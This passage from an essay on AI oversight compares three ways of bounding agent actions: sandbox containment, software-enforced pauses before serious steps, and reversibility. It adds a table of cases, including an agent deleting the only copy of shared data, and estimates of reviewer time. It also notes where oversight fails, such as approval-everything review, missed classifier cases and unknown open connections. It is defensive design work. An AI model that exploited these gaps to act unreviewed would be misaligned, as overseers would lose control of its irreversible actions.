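The line could also be drawn in two other places. One is whether the AI can reach outside its sandbox. Anthropic calls limiting that reach containment, and describes it as supervising what an agent is able to do instead of what it does. Engineers can check a network rule before a run starts, without predicting the effect of any command. However, Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures happened in this area, and the 2026 incidents began with a connection that nobody knew was open. A line based on reach also misses the danger in answers, because an answer has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

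The other line is whether anyone reviews the output before it has an effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should stop when it lacks information, can't confirm the state of things, or has no clear permission for a serious step, and that software should enforce the pause. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, enforcement blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left the agents usable in 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised scenarios. Asking a person to approve everything seems to work much less well, judging by the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers caught.

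| Case | Can people undo it? | Does it reach outside the sandbox? | Would review beforehand help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student in a sandbox, then wiping it | Yes | Only through whatever people keep | Little, since a mistake costs only time |
| Deleting the only copy of shared data | No | Yes | Yes, if the command waits for approval |
| Telling a stranger a dangerous fact | No | Yes, through the stranger | Yes, if someone else reads the answer first |
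| Writing a wrong safety assessment | Yes, until someone relies on it and lasting harm follows | Yes, through the people who rely on it | Only if reviewers find the error |

Reversibility is probably most useful for deciding where to direct human attention. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 5,000 calls would need almost 42 hours. Reviewing only the 40 irreversible ones would take 20 minutes, and she might look at them more carefully. But something has to pick out those 40 first, and a classifier that recognised 90 per cent of them would miss four, which would then run unreviewed.

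By the same reasoning, the few steps in the safety assessment that deserve slow review are the decisions to deploy. Reviewers could read everything before release and still approve a flawed system, because the remaining errors would be the ones they were worst at finding.
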